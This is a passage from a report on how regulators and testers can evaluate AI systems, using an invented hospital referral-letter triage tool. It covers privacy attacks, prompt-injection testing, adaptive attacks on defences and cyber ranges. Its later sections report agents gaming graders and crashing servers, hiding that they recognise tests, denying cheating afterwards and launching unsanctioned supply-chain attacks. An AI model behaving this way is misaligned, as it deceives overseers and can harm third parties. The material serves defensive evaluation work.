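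The hospital could instead have clerks sort each letter before they see the tool's mark. According to *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that make people think first reduce over-reliance, but that users like them less than easier ones. A company that picks its screen design by user ratings may therefore pick the more dangerous one. Making clerks sort every letter first would take up most of the time the tool saves, so it makes sense mainly for letters where an error is likely or would be serious.

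Behaviour also changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then returned to their old habits. Clerks might instead come to rely on the tool more after months of correct marks. The hospital should repeat the trial after a few months and keep a record of how often clerks overrule the tool.

### Explanations can be faithful without being useful

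The tool might show a reason beside each mark, such as "urgent: unexplained weight loss". Testers would need one test to check whether the weight loss influenced the mark, and another to check whether seeing the reason helps the clerk decide.

An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what produced the output. To check this, the testers take 100 letters marked urgent and make two copies of each. They delete the sentence containing the stated reason from one copy and a different sentence of similar length from the other. If the first deletion changes the mark for 70 letters and the second for only 5, the stated reasons clearly matter. An unchanged mark is harder to interpret, because a letter that mentions both weight loss and bleeding may stay urgent when only one is deleted. The testers can then delete both symptoms, or check whether deleting one lowers the tool's score.

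They can also add an irrelevant cue that changes the output and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with multiple-choice questions, arranging the examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". Language models then chose "(A)" more often, but their explanations gave plausible reasons without mentioning the pattern.

The testers measure usefulness by repeating the clerk trial with and without explanations and counting correct decisions. They should report results separately for right and wrong marks, because an explanation that makes clerks agree more often will improve their decisions on the right marks and worsen them on the wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on 122 low-confidence questions, one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17 points where the model was right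 but brought no significant gain where it was wrong.

Explanations often fail this test. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which people relied more on incorrect recommendations when these came with free-form explanations or with highlights showing which parts of the input influenced the output. Highlighting methods aim to be faithful, so faithfulness evidently isn't enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes raise trust in wrong advice.

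Evidence the user can check seems to work better. The court assistant first picks out quotations, confirms that they appear in the case file and then writes a recommendation based on them. The reader can open the page to check them. This may partly explain why the law students caught most of the errors, but all the students with the assistant saw quotations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the quotations.

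For the referral tool, quotations would help most with "urgent" marks. A letter is routine because it contains nothing alarming, and no single quotation can show that. A wrong "routine" mark could therefore come with an accurate quotation about a sore knee even though the letter mentions bleeding on page two. The testers should check letters marked "routine" in particular, since a wrong mark there can harm a patient.

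### What privacy tests measure

If the company trained its model on patients' letters, the model may have memorised some of them. A *membership inference* test measures how well an attacker who already has a letter can tell whether it was in the training data. A letter's presence in the training data can be sensitive in itself, for instance if all the training letters came from a cancer clinic.

The testers need letters that the company used for training and similar ones that it did not. They run an attack on both sets, usually by checking whether the model assigns unusually high probability to a letter's wording. Average accuracy is a misleading way to report the result. Suppose the attack flags 50 of 1,000 training letters and 1 of 1,000 others. It classifies only 52% of the letters correctly, barely better than chance, but 98% of the letters it flags are training letters, so the model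 does leak information about those 50 patients. The testers should therefore report how many training letters the attack finds at a very low rate of false alarms.

The two sets have to match closely. If the training letters are from 2024 and the others from 2026, the attack may only be detecting the difference in year.

A *data extraction* test measures whether an attacker can get the text itself. The testers give the model the beginning of a training letter and check whether it continues word for word. A more exact version needs the company's help before training. The company plants an invented patient with a random six-digit number in the training data, and the testers later rank all one million possible numbers by how likely the model finds them:

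exposure = log₂(possible numbers) − log₂(rank of the planted number)

If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is about 20. If the model has not memorised the number, its rank is random, and a rank in the middle gives an exposure of 1.

Both tests show only what a particular attack achieved, and a better attack may recover more. They may also have little relevance to the product. If the company rents its model and has never trained it on patients' letters, leaks are more likely to come from stored requests, logs and summaries that mix up two patients. Testers can check for mix-ups by sending in letters about invented patients and searching the other outputs for their details. They can check the contract for how long the supplier keeps the letters.

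### Checks that need documents and judgement

As with that contract, testers have to assess much of trustworthiness by reading something or asking someone. AI Verify handles these parts with process checks. Each check lists an outcome, a process for achieving it and the evidence that would prove it. The company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add details. For human oversight, for example, the evidence includes documents showing that the people who review a model are not those who train and deploy it, and that the company has considered having the system refer uncertain cases to a human. The original software had technical tests for only three principles: fairness, explainability and robustness (AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023)).

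A "yes" often proves only that a document exists. The hospital may have a procedure for overruling the tool that no clerk has ever opened. In *Human review*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, also expects reviewers to have appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence. An assessor can check this by picking a few overruled marks from the log and asking the clerks what happened next. If a manager complained about the delay, the clerks have less authority than the procedure gives them.

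For the referral tool, the work divides roughly like this:

| Property | Tests can measure | Documents and interviews can show | Someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The gap in missed urgent letters | Whether patients had a say in what counts as fair | How large a gap is tolerable |
| Human oversight | The share of wrong marks that clerks correct | Whether clerks have the time and authority to overrule | How many errors they must catch |
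| Explanation | Whether the stated reason matters and helps | Whether patients learn that a tool sorted their letter | How much explanation a patient is owed |
| Privacy | What known attacks recover | The legal basis, storage periods and supplier contracts | Whether the benefit justifies using the letters |

Companies prefer documents to tests because documents are cheaper and rarely report problems. An authority should not accept a document where a test is feasible. Australia already requires its government agencies to test human control and explainability, under criteria in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27*.

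### What Singapore's pilot learned about whole applications

Before Singapore opened its Global AI Assurance Sandbox, it ran a pilot in which 16 specialist firms tested 17 applications built on language models, including a hospital's report summariser and an airport's chatbot. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes their methods. The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot provides evidence about how to test applications but little about how good these ones were.

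Testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except for general risks such as offensive content, because no benchmark covers a particular company's documents and customers. They had trouble finding or creating suitable test data for 13 of the 17 applications. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work, far less than the 60 person-days in the invented budget. Most testers used a few hundred cases, which is too few to measure rare failures or gaps between small groups.

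It is easy to underestimate how many test requests are needed. Catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 92,000 requests. A guest article in the report, by a co-founder of one testing firm, puts the number at about 10,000, which would catch the failure only 63% of the time.

The most useful lesson came from testing Changi General Hospital's application, which summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up examinations. The testing firm Softserve checked both the final recommendation and the facts the model had extracted from the reports, then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline. If a recommendation is wrong, this shows whether the model misread the report or misapplied the rule. Medical experts also had to help choose the measures, because a standard score for summaries may give every fact the same weight,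 but a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps can be useless even if the rest is correct.

Twelve of the 17 applications had a human in the loop, meaning a person who checked or acted on the output. The report lists the risks that companies considered most important, including inaccuracy, unfair bias and data disclosure, but the list does not include the risk that this person stops checking the output.

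## Testing cybersecurity

A security test needs attacks that change in response to the defence, because an attacker who finds one trick blocked tries another. The crooked scans and spelling errors used in the robustness tests don't change when the company improves its tool. Before designing the attacks, testers have to decide whose attacks to imitate.

### Who attacks, with what access and to gain what

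Security testers begin with a *threat model*, a description of who might attack the system, what they can reach and what they want. The taxonomy of attacks on AI by NIST (2025) sorts them by the type of system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. A threat model for the referral tool could use the last three:

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Goal |
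|---|---|---|---|
| Patient or family doctor | The text of one letter | The date of the appointment | To be seen sooner |
| Clinic that sends hundreds of letters | The text of all of them | Which letters led to early appointments | To get all its patients seen sooner |
| Criminal | Anything connected to the internet | Published software flaws | Patients' data or a ransom |
| Employee of the company or a supplier | Training data, model or instructions | Almost everything | Money or revenge |
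| Competitor | The tool, as a paying customer | Every mark it gives | A copy of the product |

The patient and the family doctor have the least skill, but they are probably the most common attackers, because they only have to send a letter. The hospital's firewall doesn't stop them, since the hospital wants to receive letters.

Testers also need a rule for what counts as an attack. A doctor who invents symptoms would mislead a specialist as well as the tool, and "please see this patient soon" is normal in a referral. Testers can count an attack as successful if added text changes the tool's mark but would not change a specialist's.

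The patients, doctors and clinics in the table want letters to be marked urgent. Someone who made other patients' urgent letters look routine would do far more harm, although few people have both the motive and the access. The tests should cover both kinds of manipulation.

### The attack classes in the AI Act, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP list

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names several kinds of attack that providers have to guard against where appropriate:

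- **Data poisoning.** Someone slips wrong examples into the training data, such as letters about bleeding labelled "routine".
- **Model poisoning.** Someone tampers with a ready-made component, such as a model the company downloaded.
- **Adversarial examples.** Someone alters an input so that the model makes a mistake.
- **Confidentiality attacks.** Someone extracts information about the training data or the model.

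The article also lists "model flaws", a term too vague to test separately. It does not mention *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material given to a language model. The model receives this material and the company's instructions as one stretch of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the company's instructions from the attacker's. Lawyers could classify prompt injection as a kind of adversarial example, but testers should include it either way.

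Security practitioners consider prompt injection the most serious problem of all. In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its rankings of software risks, published a new list for products built on language models. OWASP (2026) describes the list as based on thousands of real incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection again ranks first, even though relatively few incidents have been recorded. The ranking therefore doesn't measure how often attacks happen. The low count is not very reassuring, because a hospital that never looks for hidden instructions won't report any.

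The three lists match up roughly as follows. The OWASP categories come from SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

| AI Act | NIST | OWASP | Test for the referral tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data, targeted and backdoor poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Add mislabelled letters to a copy of the training data and count how many the company's checks catch |
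| Model poisoning | Model poisoning, including through suppliers | Supply chain risks; data and model poisoning | Trace where each component came from and whether anyone changed it |
| Adversarial examples | Evasion | No close match | Search for small changes of wording that flip the mark |
| Confidentiality attacks | Membership inference; data, prompt and model extraction | Sensitive information disclosure; hidden context exposure | Plant an invented patient's details and try to retrieve them |
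| Not named | Direct and indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Hide instructions in letters and count the changed marks |

Testers should cite NIST's classes by name as well as code number, because NIST's web page for the full taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), lists an error on one page of the index.

Another OWASP category, "unbounded consumption", would cover a letter that makes the model write for so long that other letters have to wait, so testers should record the time and cost of processing each letter. OWASP also lists "excessive agency", which means that a system has more power than its task requires. This hardly applies to a tool that only marks letters, but it would if the tool could also cancel appointments.

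NIST leaves ordinary attacks on the surrounding computers to older taxonomies. A test facility can't leave them out, because Article 15 applies to the whole system. *AI Regulatory Sandboxes between the AI Act and the GDPR* (Baldini and Francis) points out that a product like ChatGPT includes cloud servers, data-preparation software and backups as well as the model. Established security methods work for those parts, but methods for protecting the model are less mature.

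### The procedure

A full security test has five stages, which run roughly from the cheapest and best understood to the most open-ended.

1. **Conventional penetration test.** Security testers try to break into the servers, login pages and databases, as they would with any software. This comes first because nobody needs to outwit a language model if the clerk's screen accepts the password "1234". The testers report the flaws by severity and how long the company took to fix each one.
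2. **Supply-chain check.** The company lists every component with its version and source. The testers look for known flaws, compare the fingerprints of the files with those the suppliers published, and check whether any model file runs hidden code when someone opens it.
3. **Automated attack suite.** A program sends a large set of known attacks and counts the successes. It is cheap to repeat, so testers can use it to compare versions of a product.
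4. **Human red team.** *Red teaming* is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. People can notice that an attack almost worked and change it.
5. **Retest.** After the company has repaired the flaws, the testers repeat the old attacks and let the red team attack the repairs.

The supply-chain check is the main protection against backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, so testers are unlikely to find it by trying inputs. They have to rely on evidence about where the model and its data came from. A company that rents its model often can't provide much of this evidence, but it can at least name the supplier and version and show how it learns of changes.

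The automated suite needs a control group, because a language model may mark the same letter differently on two runs. The testers should also run the letters with a harmless sentence of similar length in place of the hidden instruction. If the harmless sentence changes as many marks as the instruction does, the instruction isn't the cause.

For the referral tool, the red team should include a security specialist and a doctor who writes referrals, because the doctor knows what would look natural in a letter. The test plan sets their hours, their access and the systems they may attack. The report should also give the hours, because failing to break in after two hundred hours is much stronger evidence of security than failing after two.

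A retest has to include new attacks as well as old ones. OpenAI, for instance, runs regression tests to check that GPT-6 Astra still resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Such tests show when an update has undone a fix, but they can't find new attacks. The testers should also repeat the accuracy test, because a filter against hidden instructions might delete a doctor's legitimate request to see a patient soon.

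### What the open tools cover

No single open-source tool covers all five stages:

| Tool | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ZAP | Flaws in web pages and interfaces | The model |
| ModelScan | Hidden code in model files | Backdoors in the weights |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks, mostly on conventional machine learning | Most attacks on language-model products |
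| garak | Known jailbreaks, prompt injections and data leaks, sent to a language model automatically | Attacks designed for one product |
| PyRIT | Building blocks for automated attacks, including conversations that adapt to the model's answers | The goals and scoring rules, which testers adapt to the product |
| AgentDojo | Prompt injection against agents with simulated e-mail, banking and travel tools | The tools and documents of a real product |

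Coverage in such a table means only that a tool contains some tests of that kind. Garak could show whether well-known attacks work on the underlying model, but it has no referral letters and doesn't check for a changed mark, which is the failure that matters. The testers would probably use ZAP for the web pages and write their own letter test in PyRIT or Inspect, the British toolkit described earlier. They wouldn't need ModelScan if the company rents its model, because there would be no file to scan.

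### The hidden-instruction test

In the invented test, the testers hide ten different instructions in each of 30 letters, which makes 300 attempts. The tool changes its mark in 12 of them. None of the control letters changes. The same 12 successes can look mild or alarming, depending on how the testers count them:

| Measure | Invented result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | 12 of 300, or 4% | An average attack from this set |
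| Success rate of the best instruction | 6 of 30, or 20% | An attacker who has learned which instruction works best |
| Share of letters changed by at least one instruction | 9 of 30, or 30% | An attacker who can try all ten |

The test plan allowed no changed marks, so the tool fails by any of these measures. If the plan had set a limit of 5% without naming the measure, the company could have claimed a pass.

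The company then adds a filter that removes text addressed to the model. The testers repeat the same 300 attempts and none succeeds. The rule of three doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, so this result doesn't show that the success rate is at most 1%. The company also knew which attacks the filter had to block.

So a tester studies how the filter works and writes 100 new attempts to get past it. Five succeed, and the tool fails again. The confidence interval for 5 out of 100 runs from about 2% to 11%, but it applies only to attacks like this tester's, and a more skilled tester might succeed much more often.

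An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. The attacker could then reuse the instruction that worked. The testers should therefore put each of the five successful instructions into fresh letters and measure how reliably it works.

How serious the 5% is depends on the threat model. A patient sends one letter, learns the result weeks later and knows nothing about the filter, so the figure probably overstates what a patient could do alone. But a customer with a copy of the tool can test instructions repeatedly, and if they post one that works online, anyone could use it.

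The company may do better to limit what a successful attack can achieve than to improve the filter again. In the accuracy test, the tool marked 276 of 2,000 letters urgent, which is about 28 a day. If a clerk reads each of those letters before booking an appointment, most queue-jumpers gain nothing. This doesn't protect patients whose urgent letters an attacker has made look routine. For them, the hospital could have a clerk read every letter the filter finds suspicious, and the testers can measure how many honest letters that would include.

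### Why fixed attack sets overstate security

Researchers have found the same gap in real systems, often much wider than in the invented example. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (NIST, 2025) describes tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red teamers then developed new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded in 81%. The average success rate also rose from 57% to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times instead of once.

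Other researchers attacked defences that had been published as effective. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), Zhan and colleagues adapted their attacks to eight defences and broke all eight, with success rates above 50%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks raised them above 90% for most.

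The developers had usually tested their defences against a fixed list of older attacks. None of these attacks was designed to beat the new defence, so a filter can score perfectly by recognising familiar wording. Nasr and colleagues used automated search as well as people, and they had more time and computing power than someone trying to get an earlier appointment would have. Their results show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set is weak evidence of security, but they don't predict how often attacks on a particular product will succeed.

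Newer models resist indirect prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at these low rates, attacks succeeded against every model, more than 8,000 times in total.

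Fixed sets are still useful because they test every product against the same attacks, which makes the scores comparable. Adaptive results are harder to compare because they depend partly on the tester's skill. A facility should report the two separately and never average them. For the referral tool, combining 0 of 300 with 5 of 100 would give 1.25%, a rate that doesn't apply to any attacker in the threat model.

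### Can a general-purpose model attack other systems?

All these tests treat the AI system as a target. Testers of frontier models also have to find out whether a model can break into other people's systems. This ability is separate from resistance to attack, since a model can ignore every hidden instruction and still hack skillfully when its user asks. The two risks combine in an agent, because someone who takes control of it can also use its hacking skills.

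For such tests, Britain's AISI builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results for a much harder range. Experts had reviewed the network's security design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

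| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours in the headline and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

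The conditions of the test affect what one can conclude from it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists most of them:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking.
- The network had automatic security controls, but no security team watched it or responded.
- It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.
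- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no passwords.
- The models had no internet access.

The setup error most affects the claim that the models "broke in". The models started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold, so the result is strong evidence that they can move through a hardened network but weaker evidence that they can enter one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. The lack of defenders also matters, because in an earlier outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

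Some conditions, such as the lack of internet access, made the task harder for the models, and AISI regards the result as a lower limit on what they can do. It also supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. According to OpenAI, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A simulated network can provide evidence for the second criterion but not much for the first.

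Testers also need to know whether a model attacks without being asked. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A cyber range where the model is told to break in can't measure this, so testers need a separate test in which the assigned task is harmless.

### The equipment for testing attack capability

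Building the range cost far more than running the models. The 23 completed Astra runs cost roughly $7,000 at the median prices. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the network. Three engineers (an invented number) working on it throughout would have cost about €240,000 at the rates in the earlier budget. The models solved the range on first use, although it was supposed to remain difficult for some time. A facility that tests frontier models therefore has to keep budgeting for new ranges.

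It also needs several things that a facility testing referral tools can do without:

- servers that can run a whole simulated network and restore it to the same state before each run
- an automatic check of what the model can reach at the start, which might have caught AISI's setup error
- defenders, either people or software, who respond to the attack
- staff to watch runs that last one or two days
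- an agreement with the developer for access without safeguards
- a procedure for reporting flaws that a model discovers in commercial software, since real companies may use the same software

Isolation matters even more here than for ordinary products, as AISI's incident in July showed. Few national sandboxes should build all this themselves. The company behind the referral tool can't change how well its rented model hacks, so its testers can use published results on the model's hacking ability. They should spend their time testing what an attacker who took control of the tool could reach in the hospital's network.

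### Testing for AI and cybersecurity law together

The same security tests may have to satisfy several laws. The Cyber Resilience Act lets member states set up sandboxes for products with digital elements but, unlike the AI Act, does not require them to. Ciarravano and Seferi note that these sandboxes are intended mainly for small companies. Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025), in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem*, propose building these optional sandboxes into the mandatory AI ones.

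Under the proposal, the AI authority would handle risk classification and transparency, the cybersecurity authority would guide the search for vulnerabilities, and the data protection authority would supervise the use of personal data. The authorities would choose a lead for each project. One sandbox plan would cover both laws, and so would the final documents.

If the authorities coordinate, a single penetration test could serve them all. Otherwise, the company might pay for similar tests twice and receive conflicting advice. Baldini and Francis see the same danger with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has its own security requirement in Article 32. Data protection authorities and AI authorities can both claim responsibility for the security of a high-risk system that uses personal data.

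The Digital Omnibus has strengthened the case for joint testing. Some systems now meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement through the Cyber Resilience Act, so the cybersecurity authority's view may decide whether they meet the cybersecurity requirements of both laws. An authority used to firewalls and software updates might not think to test for instructions hidden in a letter. In a joint project, the AI authority could make sure that this test stays in the plan.

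The Cyber Resilience Act as adopted excludes products covered by the EU's medical device regulations, which have their own security requirements. Longo and colleagues are therefore wrong to give an AI-enabled medical device as an example of a product that must comply with both acts. If the referral tool counts as a medical device, the hospital project would need to involve the medical device authority instead. The parties should therefore settle the product's legal status before deciding whom to invite. Joint projects also take more coordination, and a small cybersecurity authority may not have a specialist available for each one.

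### The state of the standards

Testers don't yet have a finished European standard for how much security Article 15 of the AI Act requires. The planned standard, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity for AI systems, was still a draft when the first standard supporting the Act, on quality management, came out.

ETSI, another of Europe's official standards bodies, has moved faster. Its EN 304 223, announced in January 2026, sets baseline security requirements for AI under 13 principles, from design to the end of a system's life. A facility can already use it as a checklist for the supply chain, the documentation and the testing process. But it was not written as a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so a provider that follows it gets no legal presumption of meeting Article 15. It also sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so the parties in each project have to set the pass mark for attacks that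 use hidden instructions.

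## Checking that the test results can be believed

The testers now have figures for the referral tool: a sensitivity of 93%, a drop of 7 percentage points on damaged letters and 5 successful attacks in 100. Wrong reference answers and unreliable graders can distort such figures. But a result can mislead even when every answer and calculation is right. The test may measure the wrong thing, or the system may have seen the test items before, recognise the test or cheat. Testers may also get weaker performance from the system than its users will, or test a different version from the one that goes on sale.

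### When a test measures something else

*Construct validity* is how well a test score reflects the property the test is supposed to measure. A spelling test has high construct validity for spelling but low for writing talent. A benchmark of medical exam questions may measure memory of textbooks more than the ability to judge a messy letter.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well language-model benchmarks do in this respect. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark. They found that:

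- 78% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness"
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks
- 12% took all their test items from material that happened to be at hand, and another 27% took some of them from such material
- 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

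The experts agreed only moderately with one another. On 46 papers that two of them reviewed, their agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.52, compared with 0.83 for the invented specialists who sorted the referral letters. The share of "contested" definitions is therefore a rough figure, although there is little room to disagree about whether a paper contains a statistical test. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference.

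Low validity often shows in the errors. Suppose the testers read the 14 urgent letters that the tool missed and find that it answered "urgent, within two weeks" on nine of them, while the scoring software accepted only the single word "urgent". The test would then have measured whether the tool followed a format. Validity may also be low if two tests of the same property give very different results.

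The remedy is to define the property in a sentence, draw the test items from the real task and claim no more than the items support. The referral test uses the hospital's own letters, so its items come from the real task. If the company offers a high score on a medical licensing exam instead, the authority should treat it as background information.

### When the system has seen the test before

A language model that has seen the test questions during training can score higher without being more capable. This problem, called *contamination*, can happen unintentionally because developers train models on huge collections of web pages. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new public benchmarks into code repositories and forums, where they are hard to filter out.

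Most methods for detecting contamination work like the membership inference test described earlier, but look for test items instead of patients' letters. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions. They then checked whether each of ten such methods could tell those questions from the other half.

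The researchers measured the chance that a method rates a random seen question as more suspicious than a random unseen one, so guessing would score 50%. Several methods reached about 73% on one of the models. The best reached 89%, but it assumes the tester knows what kind of data the developer used. When they then trained the models further by trial and error, the methods did worse, although the contaminated models kept much of their advantage. When they contaminated an advanced reasoning model in its last stage of training, most methods did little better than guessing.

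If a detector flags that a model has seen the test items, that is a reason to get new ones, but the lack of a flag is not evidence that the model hasn't seen them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that detectors are less reliable when the model has seen a paraphrase of the items, and that none can certify that a benchmark will stay uncontaminated. Many detectors also need the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which a company that rents its model may be unable to supply.

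Unpublished items, or items newer than the model, are safer because the model can't have seen them. Fresh items are easy to get for the referral tool because the hospital receives 2,000 letters in ten working days, about 200 of them urgent. Suppose the tool finds 176 of the urgent letters, or 88%, compared with 93% in the main test. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 11 points, so chance could explain the difference. The contamination in Wang and colleagues' study raised one model's scores by about nine points on average, and a test of this size would usually reveal a gap that large.

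A gap still doesn't prove contamination, because two weeks of letters may differ from a year of letters. Doctors often copy the medical history from one letter to the next, so the testers should also remove fresh letters about patients whose earlier letters the company used to build the tool.

### When the system recognises the test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave in an invented situation. If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect one.

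The figure does not mean that the model was certain in 96% of cases, or that it changed its behaviour. How often the model suspects a test during real work also matters. If it suspected a test in 90% of real jobs too, its suspicion would hardly distinguish tests from real work, and it might behave equally well in both.

Testers can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but it may not mention this. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Testers with access to the weights can also examine the model's internal states. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple classifier could use the internal states of Llama 3.3 to tell test prompts from real ones. This shows that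 the model represents the difference, but not that it acts on it.

The best way to keep models from recognising a test is to make it realistic. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and inconsistent data or tool responses can give a test away. Small details can too. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test of harmful agent behaviour in which error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark".

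For an ordinary product test, the 96% figure is much less worrying than it sounds. The referral tool reads real letters and gives each a mark, so the test looks almost exactly like normal use, and there is no obvious reason to expect the model to sort letters differently. The company has a clearer motive to make the tool perform better in tests than in normal use. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and a company could likewise send test letters to a larger, more expensive model than the one it normally uses.

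Testers can make the test look like ordinary use by giving the files ordinary names and sending them at a normal pace. After launch, the hospital can compare the share of letters the tool marks urgent with the share in the test, which was 13.8%. In a month with 4,000 letters, the two should be within about two percentage points of each other, unless the letters or the tool have changed.

### When an agent cheats

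An agent can also complete a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes two forms of this that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found in its own records. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds the answer, for instance by searching the web for a walkthrough. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a gap in the scoring. One hacking benchmark asked agents to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but some agents crashed the server instead, and the scoring software counted this as a success. At least 4.8% of the runs on that benchmark succeeded by cheating, compared with 0.3% or less on the other two benchmarks.

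How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the full range:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
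|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between neighbouring models mean little. The gap between the top and bottom models, however, is far too large to be chance. Two Google models are 55 points apart, so testers can't infer a product's behaviour from its maker. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

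The rate also depends on the task. In UK AISI's hacking tests, all five models tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not reliably admit cheating when asked afterwards, called it wrong less than half the time and often left it out of their written reasoning.

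Testers therefore have to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. Reading a few at random isn't enough. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, someone who reads 50 transcripts has a 60% chance of seeing no cheating at all. A more thorough review could go like this:

1. The testers write down what counts as cheating on each task, with examples.
2. They read some suspicious transcripts in full. Dubois and colleagues suggest successes that took very few steps, and agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.
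3. Language models review all the transcripts. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models receive the rules, the transcript and the intended solution, and each rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5.
4. People check the flagged runs, and a sample of the others to estimate how many the reviewers missed.

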